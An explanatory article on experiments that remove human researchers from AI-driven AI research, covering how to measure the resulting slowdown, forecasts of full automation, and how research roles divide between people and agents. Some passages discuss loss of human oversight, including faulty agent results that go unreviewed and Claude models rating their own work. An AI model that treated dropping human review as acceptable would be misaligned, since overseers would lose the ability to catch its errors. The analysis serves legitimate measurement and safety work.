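# Experiments that remove human researchers from AI-driven AI research

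## What a human-removal experiment is

A human-removal experiment removes some or all human researchers from an AI research workflow for a set time to measure how much progress changes. AI research here means building and improving AI systems, from choosing questions to training models and judging results. Much of that work at the leading AI companies is now done by agents, which are AI models set up to plan and act over many steps with tools such as a code editor and a computing cluster.

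In its basic form, the experiment has two arms that start with the same models, aims and compute (processor time for experiments, training and running agents). Only the staffed arm keeps its human researchers. At the end of the period, the experimenters divide the unstaffed arm's progress by the staffed arm's progress to get the retained share. The slowdown is one minus that share. As a hypothetical example, if the staffed arm makes ten units of progress in three months and the unstaffed arm makes six, the retained share is 60% and the slowdown is 40%.

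The staffed arm is necessary because conditions change during any trial. Suppose a company sent its researchers home for three months and compared the results with those from the previous three months. If a new model or a larger cluster had arrived in the meantime, the comparison could not separate its effect from the effect of removing the researchers.

People want to know how much AI research still needs humans mostly because they worry about speed and control. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, brought together researchers, forecasters and policy experts to discuss AI systems that do AI research. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), describes two risks that grow with automation: people lose some of their ability to understand and control the research, and they have less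 time to respond to what it produces. How far either problem has progressed depends partly on how much the research still needs people.

### Ablation

Machine-learning researchers already use a test with the same logic, called ablation. They remove one component of a system, run the system again and measure the loss in performance. The method comes from neuroscience. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) traces it to work on the nervous system of the fruit fly and on vertebrate and human brains. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) credits Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, with introducing the term for technical systems.

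In a small example, again with invented numbers, a speech transcription program gets 90 of every 100 words right. One part filters out background noise, and another guesses which word is likely to come next. With only the noise filter switched off, the program gets 87 words right. With only the word-guesser off, it gets 60. On this test the program depends far more on the guesser, even if the guesser uses only a hundredth of the processor time. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) explains that ablation shows whether a component is necessary for some behaviour. Ablation does not measure how much of the work the component does.

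A human-removal experiment is like an ablation study in which the component removed is the research staff. The analogy is useful partly because ablation has some known complications, which also apply to human-removal experiments.

An experimenter who removes human researchers has to decide what replaces them. Researchers face a similar choice when they ablate a layer of a neural network. They can replace its output with zeros, or with output recorded while the network was handling other text. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, describes the zeros method but uses recordings from 15 alternative prompts for its own measurements. In a research group, the experimenter could leave the human roles empty, but then an agent that needs a human's approval to launch a job would wait forever. That would test the approval settings more than the agents. Giving the vacated roles to agents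 makes the test more informative.

Compensation is another complication. *The Hydra Effect* reports that after the researchers knocked out one layer of a language model, a later layer made up part of the loss. Agents might also compensate when people leave, by taking over decisions they never had to make before. The measured loss would then be smaller than what the staff normally contribute, which would be a problem for a study of that contribution. A human-removal experiment should count the compensation, since the aim is to learn what the workflow can do without people.

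The analogy is weakest on repetition. A researcher can ablate a network in seconds, test it on identical inputs and restore it exactly, but a research group can't repeat the same three months without some of its staff. People who leave the group have also already written plans and code that keep helping the agents, which makes the group look more independent of its staff than it is.

### The workflow people would leave

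*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. This section also separates writing code from design, and deciding what to do next from analysis, which gives six stages. An imaginary project can illustrate them. A team wonders whether deleting near-duplicate documents from its training data would make a small language model better at answering science questions.

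Somebody first has to choose that question over dozens of others that need the same compute. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. But deciding what a laboratory should work on for the next year is a much broader job than picking the better of two ideas, and a bad choice there does the most harm.

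The team then designs the experiment, deciding how similar two documents must be to count as duplicates, how large a model to train, what to compare it with, and how many times to repeat the training to avoid mistaking a lucky run for a real gain.

AI has advanced furthest at the coding stage. The filter, training script and scoring program all have clear specifications, and mistakes in them often produce error messages. Participants at the Georgetown workshop already saw coding as one of the areas where AI was most valuable.

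Running the job can be as simple as starting the program. On a large cluster, it also means spreading the work across many machines and watching for crashes or signs that training has gone wrong. Chan and colleagues note that people supervising large training runs rely on rules of thumb and step in when problems arise, and that there is little data on how well AI systems can take over this work.

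Next the team interprets the result. Suppose the model trained on filtered data scores two points higher. The filter may have worked as intended, or it may have accidentally raised the proportion of science text in the data, or a bug may have let some of the test questions into the training set. The code can run without errors in all three cases.

Finally, someone decides whether to repeat the finding on a larger model, change the filter or drop the idea, and that decision sets the question for the next round of the loop. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of this kind of judgement at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The test measured whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose quickly, from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in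 April 2026, but the test covered only single decisions within projects that people had already chosen.

Toner and colleagues divide most of these tasks between two jobs. Research engineers write code, fix bugs and keep experiments running, while research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, make sense of surprises and allocate compute. They also rank the work by level, with engineering at the bottom, followed by experiments, ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. Full automation has to include the top levels, but they knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy.

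In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* (2026), researchers gave frontier agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and asked the papers' original authors to grade the output. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Two papers are a small sample, but a measure of automation that counted only engineering would have put this work at 100%.

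### Share of work and dependence on people

Companies and journalists most often quote the share of work that AI does. The Decoder reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude writes over 90% of the company's code. It also reports that human code review is the company's new bottleneck. Both can be true because the share of work that AI does doesn't measure how much the workflow depends on people.

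Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up one part of a system, helps to show how they come apart. If AI takes over a fraction *p* of a project's working time and does that part *s* times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With *p* at 0.9 and *s* at 10, the project goes about five times faster. The speedup never exceeds 10 times, however large *s* becomes, because people still spend as long as before on the remaining tenth. This calculation assumes that people are there to do that tenth. If they leave and no agent can do it, the project never finishes.

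Removing people need not stop the research, however. Suppose agents spend 90 hours on a project and people spend 10 choosing the question and judging the result. If agents can do the people's part but need 40 hours for it, each project takes 130 hours and the retained share is 100/130, or about 77%. If they need only 10 hours but judge so poorly that half of the finished projects are worthless, the retained share is 50%. If they cannot do it at all, the share is zero. These numbers are made up, but AI did 90% of the work at the outset in every case, so one cannot infer the retained share from that figure.

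Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes a similar point about farming in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. A modern farm's yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, and would fall by 100% without people, since no tractor plants and harvests by itself. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive. A very large contribution from AI therefore does not imply that people contribute little.

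Benchmarks have a different weakness, which is that they usually test a model on separate, well-defined tasks. Chan and colleagues observe that most of those tasks involve software engineering rather than choosing research ideas. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and argues that measuring this requires evidence from inside companies.

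Such evidence now exists for speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside look at one company so far. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, staffing figures, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

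An exact figure for acceleration would not answer the removal question, because it compares people who have AI with people who had less of it, while the unstaffed arm has no people. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers' own work about tenfold, as though they had ten days for each calendar day. This figure is a multiplier on human work, so it doesn't measure what AI would achieve without people. The retained share could still be close to zero or close to one.

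A low retained share would also not be evidence that AI was contributing little. The essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that tests of how well AI does research alone are a poor guide to how quickly a laboratory is speeding up, because a laboratory can gain a great deal by automating the parts of the work that take up its researchers' time.

The share of research work done by AI still has some use as a statistic, because we would expect it to rise on the way to full automation. But we would also expect it to rise in what Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie", where researchers hand over each task as AI masters it and then find that further progress needs a new kind of human contribution. Temporarily removing the human researchers is one way to tell these two cases apart.

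### From thought experiment to trial

The idea of removing human researchers entered the discussion as a definition. Forecasters who wanted to predict when AI would fully automate AI research needed to say what would count. In forecasts for 2026, published in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra considered what would happen to technical progress at the leading AI company "if you fired all its members of technical staff". By Cotra's definition, AI has fully automated the research if progress would slow by less than 25%, a threshold Cotra called arbitrary. Cotra thought at the time that progress would basically stop, and gave a 10% chance that a company would meet the definition by the end of 2026.

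Cotra expanded on the guess in a later post in Planned Obsolescence, writing that agents left to themselves would probably get badly stuck and stop making progress within weeks. Cotra added that this was "not entirely obvious", since tens of thousands of agents passing notes to one another might eventually push the field forward a little. Cotra also argued that no company would bother to hand over its research when agents could only just manage it, so that moment could pass unnoticed without a deliberate trial.

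As of early December 2026, nobody has published such a trial across a whole AI company, but smaller studies exist. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and outperformed human researchers on one open problem. People chose the problem, which was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week study in which 936 agents, run by 35 laboratories, wrote papers and reviewed one another's. The human operators were not supposed to write code, debug or edit, but they set the topics, hardware and budgets. In both studies, people remained at the start of the six-stage loop.

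To run Cotra's definition as an experiment, a company would have to make four choices that a thought experiment can skip: whom to remove, how to measure progress, what to compare the unstaffed arm with, and how long to keep people away. "Members of technical staff" includes both the engineer who restarts a failed machine and the scientist who decides what the company should study next year, and removing the engineer would have different effects from removing the scientist. The definition measures progress on "relevant benchmarks", but a group might keep raising its scores for some time with old ideas. "Slowed down" implies a comparison with the pace the company would otherwise have kept, but the leading company has no equivalent in which to measure that pace.

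The definition doesn't specify how long the experiment should last, and a company might want to keep it short because idle researchers are expensive. But the absence of some human work, such as choosing research directions, slows progress only after weeks or months. If the agents already have a long list of good experiments to run when the people leave, progress could barely slow in the first week, but the agents could run out of worthwhile experiments by the end of the quarter.

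## What the size of the slowdown tells us

As a formula, the retained share is

R = (progress of the unstaffed arm) / (progress of the staffed arm)

If R is 0, research stopped when the people left. If R is 1, their absence made no difference during the trial, though it might have in a longer one. R can also exceed 1, which would mean people were slowing the agents down.

Cotra's definition of full automation limits the slowdown to 25%, so it requires an R above 0.75. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, sets the limit at about 5%, or an R of 0.95. Greenblatt's standard could require far more capable AI than Cotra's, although the two sound similar.

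### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) describes three thresholds. AI reaches adequacy in a field when R first rises above zero, meaning that AI can make some progress alone. According to Cotra, this has never happened in any major sector of the economy. AI reaches parity when removing the AIs would slow the field more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when R passes 1 and removing the people raises output. Cotra's 25% criterion for full automation falls somewhat beyond parity.

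R is enough to check for adequacy and supremacy, but checking for parity requires a second comparison, in which the AIs are removed instead of the humans. Forecasters set up this comparison in different ways. Greenblatt compares firing all the humans with going back to the AI of 2020. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This test is stricter than Cotra's because a company's actual staff are not all among the best in the world.

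The second comparison is easier to estimate. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI is making the company's overall progress 1.7 times faster. Removing the AI would therefore cut progress by 41%, to 59% (1/1.7) of its current pace. By that estimate, Anthropic is already at parity if it would keep more than 59% of its pace without its researchers, but nobody has measured how much it would keep. The 59% is only a rough guide, since people who are used to working with agents might do worse without them than they did before they had them.

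In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI had probably not reached even adequacy, because agents working alone would get stuck. A March post in Planned Obsolescence considers how they might avoid this. A project that takes months, unlike an hour of debugging, divides fairly naturally into smaller jobs for several workers. If manager agents could divide any project into pieces of about 80 hours, and all the agents kept good enough records, they might be able to continue indefinitely without any of them understanding the whole project. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months, and AI systems still seemed worse than human researchers at research judgement and creativity.

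Greenblatt's own trials in early 2026 fit that view. After an hour or two of written guidance, agents did what Greenblatt judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects whose results were easy to check. On an AI research task, improving something people had already heavily optimised, they made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They were not very good at finding ideas or deciding which ones to pursue. The agents did make some progress on this one task, but adequacy concerns a whole field, where somebody also has to choose the tasks.

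In April, Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years and would not have been totally shocked if it had already arrived. Cotra thought parity might take another couple of years and supremacy would probably follow within a year, because parity would in effect give the field millions of researchers instead of thousands. According to Redwood Research, Cotra's median date for parity was early 2030 and Greenblatt's was early 2031. Greenblatt gave a 30% chance of parity by the end of 2028 and about a 26% chance of full automation by then.

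Forecasters shortened their timelines considerably in November 2026, after METR's assessment. Cotra wrote that the findings, taken naively, pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. Everyone in Lifland's group now thinks that the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, the member who expected it soonest had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Davidson (2026) also concluded in *Updates from METR report* that full automation was closer than it had seemed. But these updates are based mostly on measured acceleration, and estimating the retained share from that requires a model of how human and AI labour combine.

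### Why the two losses need not add up to 100%

As in Cotra's farming example, the two losses can add up to more than 100%. They add up to exactly 100% only if human and AI labour are interchangeable. Economists handle the other cases with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. One common form is

Y = [aH^r + (1 − a)A^r]^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Here Y is research output, H is human labour, A is AI labour, and *a* is the weight on human labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of labour can replace the other.

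As an invented example, give the two kinds of labour equal weight (*a* = 0.5), and suppose a company has one unit of human labour, four units of AI labour and an elasticity of 2. Then r is 0.5, and the formula takes square roots, averages them and squares the result:

- With both, output is (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2)² = 2.25.
- Without people, it is (0.5 × 2)² = 1.
- Without AIs, it is (0.5 × 1)² = 0.25.

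Output falls by 56% without the people and by 89% without the AIs. The company has therefore reached parity, but it is far from meeting the 25% criterion.

The two losses add up to about 144%. Multiplying out the square in the first line splits the 2.25 units into 0.25 that people would produce alone, 1 that the AIs would produce alone, and 1 that they produce only by working together. That last unit is lost whichever side leaves, so it counts towards both losses.

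How large this shared part is depends on the elasticity. The table keeps the labour and weights of the example and changes only σ.

| Elasticity of substitution | Loss without people | Loss without AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (interchangeable labour) | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | 33% | 83% |
| 2 | 56% | 89% |
| 1.25 | 94% | 99% |
| 1 or less | 100% | 100% |

The losses add up to 100% only in the top row, which is also the only row where the company meets Cotra's criterion. The amount of AI labour a company uses is therefore not enough to predict its retained share.

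Under this model, the thresholds could also be far apart. With an elasticity of 2, the company reaches parity when it has as much AI labour as human labour, and removing either one then slows research by 75%. The company would need about 42 times as much AI labour as human labour before removing the humans slowed research by less than 25%. For Greenblatt's 5%, it would need about 1,480 times as much. Crossing these gaps could take months or decades, depending on how fast AI labour grows.

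### Whether research must stop without people

The bottom row of the table could seemingly settle the question of adequacy without an experiment. When the elasticity is below 1, r is negative, so H^r grows without limit as H approaches zero, and output falls to zero. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes a product of powers of H and A, which is also zero when either input is missing.) If human and AI labour complement each other this strongly, AI research seems unable to continue without people.

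But the same formula also gives zero output without AIs, even though people did AI research for decades before agents existed. An elasticity below 1 might describe small changes in the mix of labour quite well but still be badly wrong when one kind of labour disappears.

The zero is easier to explain in a model with separate tasks. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) treats research as a large set of complementary tasks, so weak output at one holds back the total. People can do all the tasks but machines can do only some, so removing the people leaves some tasks undone and total output falls to zero. If machines could do every task, even badly, total output would be above zero.

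Suppose a project has ten equally important tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which makes total output the harmonic mean of the ten task outputs. In the staffed arm, every task has an output of 1. In the unstaffed arm, agents match that on nine tasks but reach only a quarter of it on the tenth. The unstaffed arm then retains 10/(9 + 4), or 77%, of the staffed arm's output. If agents reach only a hundredth on the tenth task, the retained share is 10/(9 + 100), or 9%. The share falls to zero only if they cannot do that task at all.

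The tasks are equally strong complements in all three cases, so complementarity alone does not make people indispensable. The zero also depends on assuming that agents can't do some of the tasks, which is one of the things a human-removal experiment is supposed to test.

That assumption is hard to check by watching a staffed company. In Jones's model, a research group gives a task to a machine only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person. So people may still be doing some tasks that AI could do, but slowly, expensively or poorly. Nobody sees how well AI does those tasks until people stop doing them.

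### One more researcher, or faster researchers

A company deciding whether to hire needs to know what one more researcher would add, which is different from what the whole staff contributes. In the example with an elasticity of 2, losing the first tenth of human labour reduces output by 3.4%. Losing the last tenth removes 15% of the original output, because human labour is scarce by then. A trial that sent home one researcher in ten would therefore be a poor guide to the effect of removing everyone.

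Nor would a company necessarily stop hiring at parity. In the same example, the AIs matter more than the people in total, but a small addition of human labour still raises output twice as much as an equal addition of AI labour. (Which of them is the better purchase depends on the price.)

Many published estimates concern a third quantity, the speed-up that AI gives to staff. Greenblatt proposes a scale for this in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. AI is "3x" if it is as useful to a company as having its employees work three times faster, compared with using the AI systems publicly available in January 2023. Greenblatt expected 3x AI to seem about as smart as a fairly junior engineer, and 10x AI to seem like a median engineer at a top AI company. Overall AI progress would speed up less, by factors of roughly 1.6 and 3.2, because Greenblatt attributes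 only two-fifths of it to software and expects compute shortages to limit the benefit of the extra labour.

AI at the 3x level is useful partly because it works closely with people. Greenblatt treats human help as irrelevant only at a later level, where AI beats top human experts at virtually every task people can do remotely.

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate the speed-up from a figure Anthropic had published. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI did not help with the other half. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and other work, researchers would be the square root of eight, or about 2.8, times as productive.

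This estimate hardly depends on the elasticity, moving only from 2.75 to 2.91 across elasticities from 0.5 to 2. If coding and other work are strong complements, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. To produce eight times as much code in less time, they must code very quickly, which leaves them more time for everything else. If the two are good substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, so a smaller hourly speed-up explains the same amount of code. Kwa also tried a version in which AI helps less with high-stakes code, which gave 2.33 to 2.66, and settled on a central estimate of about 2.5.

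Kwa lists several reasons this estimate could be too high. AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. Correcting for the middle of that range would bring the estimate down to about 2. Researchers may also be producing a lot of code of little value, such as code that diagrams all the dependencies in a project. And they may spend too long coding because it has become fun. The developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

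Kwa thought two other problems less likely. AI might be enormously speeding up only a small amount of low-stakes code, or the mix of people who count as contributors might have changed. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out help with non-coding work. Cotra's tenfold figure from November covers all of a researcher's work, and Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

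The same 2.8-fold speed-up is compatible with very different retained shares. In Kwa's basic model, people do all the non-coding work at their old pace. If they leave, and the agents keep coding as before but do the other work at half the human pace, then with an elasticity of 1 the retained share is the square root of one half, or 71%. If the agents do that work at a tenth of the human pace, the share is 32%, and if they can't do it at all, the share is zero.

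The size of the slowdown also depends on whether it is measured in labour or in overall progress. Kwa converts between the two with a rough formula from Greenblatt, in which progress depends on labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, a 2.8-fold gain in labour makes overall progress about 1.8 times faster. In the production-function example, removing people cut labour to 44% of its original level. If both arms have the same compute, progress falls only to 64%, a slowdown of 36% instead of 56%. The exponents are uncertain. Davidson argues that the recent doubling of progress rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, although compute could still become a limit later.

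### When people reduce output

Unlike in the examples so far, people no longer add anything in chess, which Cotra uses to illustrate supremacy. Anyone who wanted to win the most games per dollar would now use a computer alone. A human-computer team can still draw against a computer if the human defers to the machine on every move, but then the human only adds to the cost.

A human-removal experiment might not detect that kind of supremacy. If both arms have the same compute and the experimenters ignore salaries, removing people who approve every decision leaves R at 1. R would rise above 1 if the unstaffed arm could spend the saved salaries on more compute, or if the people had been slowing the work down.

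Human researchers could delay the work simply by being slow. Suppose agents finish ten experiments a day, of which two are faulty, and human reviewers can check only six a day but catch every fault. The staffed arm then gets 4.8 sound results a day on average. The unstaffed arm gets eight, along with two faulty ones that nobody notices. If each faulty result wastes as much later work as one sound result contributes, the unstaffed arm makes a net gain of six a day and R is 125%. If each wastes three times as much, the net gain is two and R is 42%. A short trial could end before any of this waste appeared, and R would then appear to be 167%. These numbers are invented, but the code-review bottleneck at Anthropic is a similar problem.

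Chess is a favourable case for removing people because the rules are fixed and a program can determine who won with little computation. Most AI research is not like that. Redwood Research notes that research at AI companies typically needs either expensive experiments to check the results, or judgement to come up with ideas, set up the experiments and interpret them. People may already add little to the few parts of the work that are closer to chess, such as writing a faster version of a program from an exact specification, or testing prompts against a good benchmark that takes little compute to run.

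The limited evidence suggests that people still add a lot in other parts of the work. Even on the large software projects in Greenblatt's trials, agents often made mistakes that were obvious to a person who barely knew the project. Greenblatt expected fairly large returns from having someone advise them for 15 minutes a day, although the agents were not especially good at using the advice. Those agents ran on models from early 2026, and newer ones may need less help. Still, removing people might speed up the engineering that is easiest to check while slowing down a company's choice of experiments, and a single retained share for the whole company would combine the two effects.

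## Which people to remove and what stays in place

A company could separate those two effects by withdrawing human work one role at a time, where a role is a kind of work rather than a job title. Seven roles cover most of what people do in AI research: setting direction, designing experiments, engineering, watching runs, judging results, allocating compute and managing.

One person usually fills several roles. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* and found that engineering remained a core part of their work even as they became more senior and took on planning and management. Removing a senior researcher would therefore remove parts of several roles at once. To remove only one role, the experimenters have to restrict what people may do. For example, to stop people from judging results, they can let researchers keep writing code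 but not see or comment on the results, and have agents decide which findings to trust.

The time people spend on a role is a poor guide to how much it matters. Owen's interviewees described planning and forming hypotheses as vital but fairly quick, while coding and debugging took far more of their time. Agents have since taken over much of the coding and debugging. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), people there still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In terms of the seven roles, people have kept direction, judgement and the biggest decisions about compute.

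Engineering and watching runs both cover a range of tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that its agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. In October, agents working without human intervention finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. If a company withdrew all its engineers at once, the result would be an average across these different tasks.

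It also matters who notices a problem. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the live incident, and in about two hours Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days. Claude did nearly all of the work, but a person directed it to the problem. A trial in which no person monitored for problems would show whether agents would notice and report them on their own.

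Allocating compute now includes deciding how much the agents may spend. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. When an experiment removes those researchers, the experimenters can fix the agents' budget in advance or let the agents set it, but only the second option removes the human role in allocating compute.

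Managing has changed the most. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so staff now build tools that show them what the agents are doing. Withdrawing the managers would remove their guidance along with the work that exists only to keep them informed.

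### Epoch AI's task list

The trial's rules need a finer division than seven roles. The research group Epoch AI published one in June 2026, in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database of the tasks that make up about 1,000 American jobs. O\*NET's closest entry to a researcher at a leading AI company includes tasks as vague as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software.

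Epoch AI's researchers used existing studies and brainstorming to list over 60 tasks in six categories. One category, "Run", covers monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters working and keeping public services reliable, with a separate task list for each. The researchers split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. They tried to be especially detailed about work that needs research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe. The same rule would suit a human-removal experiment, since a single figure for a role isn't very informative if agents can already do half of the work and none of the rest.

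The researchers then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The last column of this table applies their scale to removing staff.

| Level | What AI does | What the task loses when people leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Almost everything |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | The person who drives the work and reviews all of it |
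| 3, collaborates | Large chunks, under close human direction | The person who makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | The request, the corrections and the approval |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI's researchers describe their ratings as quite subjective. The list also reflects how people work today. The researchers point out that AI systems might not need to write memos summarising their findings if they can communicate in other ways, and that future systems might make progress by routes that don't resemble human research. Experimenters should use the list to decide what to withdraw, but they shouldn't mark the unstaffed arm down for skipping tasks that only people needed.

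### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic applied Epoch AI's scale to its own research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the resulting index, along with measurements of how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates compute. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

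By these ratings, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or above, so roughly two-thirds of all the work was rated "collaborates". Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

At the "leads" level a person still makes the request, corrects the course and approves the output. Removing everyone would therefore remove some human input from every task that Anthropic measured, including the 26%. The index doesn't measure how much that input matters. It would give the same level to a task whose approver accepted the last 500 proposals unchanged and to one whose approver stopped a training run that would have wasted a month of compute.

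*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) associates the step from collaborating to leading with AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. That would be true of a task like choosing next quarter's projects. But Claude can also lead a debugging task from start to finish without choosing a research direction, so a rise in the index doesn't necessarily mean that people have handed over the decisions that matter most.

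Another weakness is that Claude models rated Claude's own work. They also relied on written records, which could easily miss decisions people make in conversation or in their heads, possibly including much of the quick but vital planning Owen's interviewees described. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to its internal data, partly to monitor metrics like this one.

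### Replacing one decision

Anthropic's test of choosing the next research step is closer to an actual removal, because it puts Claude's choice in place of the researcher's. The test drew on real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were using Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher sent the session off course for a while, then showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked them what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

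The judge preferred the older model's suggestion (Claude Opus 4.5) at about 66 of those 129 moments, or 51%, and the newer model's (Claude Mythos Preview) at about 83, or 64%. With so few moments, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 8 points.

These numbers do not mean that Claude was right 64% of the time or that it would have sped up the research by any particular amount. The judge could see where the researcher's step had led, but had to guess where Claude's would have. Anthropic warns that the test isn't a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgement, because the designers chose moments when the researcher could have done better.

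The result depends heavily on which moments are selected. According to a footnote in the same publication, Anthropic repeated the test at 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. An unstaffed arm would face both kinds of moment. If Claude wins 64% of the time when the researcher is going wrong and 20% of the time when the next step is strong, the researcher would have to be going wrong in about 68% of all decisions for Claude to win half of them.

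The test still resembles the removal of one role, since agents take over only the choice of next step. The main difference is that the researcher gets the role back straight away. In a real trial, agents would have to deal with the consequences of each choice, and nobody would step in after a bad one. As an invented example, if a project needed 20 such choices and an agent made a serious mistake on 10% of them, only 12% of projects would avoid a serious mistake. The result would therefore depend heavily on how well agents notice and undo their own mistakes.

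### Roles that cover for each other

When two roles cover for each other, a company that tests removing them one at a time and adds up the losses will underestimate the effect of removing both. Suppose the people who set direction drop most bad projects before they start, and the people who judge results drop most bad projects once some data has come in. Either group alone catches nearly all of them. In this invented case, removing either role reduces progress by 5%, and removing both reduces it by 40%. Adding up the losses from separate tests would give an estimate of only 10%.

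The Shapley value, a method from game theory named after Lloyd Shapley, divides the total loss between the roles. It averages the loss from each role's departure over every order in which the roles could leave:

- If direction goes first, its departure costs 5%, and the departure of judgement then costs another 35%.
- If judgement goes first, its departure costs 5%, and the departure of direction then costs another 35%.

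Each role therefore gets (5 + 35)/2, or 20%, and the shares add up to the full 40%. But the 20% doesn't predict the effect of any actual decision, because a fully staffed company that removes one role should expect to lose 5%, and a company that has already removed one should expect to lose another 35% when it removes the other.

Roles can also depend on each other. One of Owen's interviewees described asking an agent to try out a method from a paper. If the agent reports failure, the researcher has to work out whether the method doesn't work or the agent made a mistake. Good judgement of results and reliable engineering are each of little use without the other. Suppose that removing either role causes a 40% loss, and removing both also causes a 40% loss because losing the first role already does all the damage. Testing the roles one at a time would now suggest a combined loss of 80%. The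 Shapley value is 20% each, as before, although the company's situation is very different. Experimenters should therefore publish the loss in every arm as well as the averages.

There is little evidence about which research roles cover for each other. Anthropic uses an automated Claude reviewer to check proposed changes to its code, and found in a retrospective analysis that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. All of those bugs had passed the company's existing checks, so Claude catches some mistakes that people miss. Predicting what would happen without human reviewers would also require knowing how many of the bugs they catch would get past Claude.

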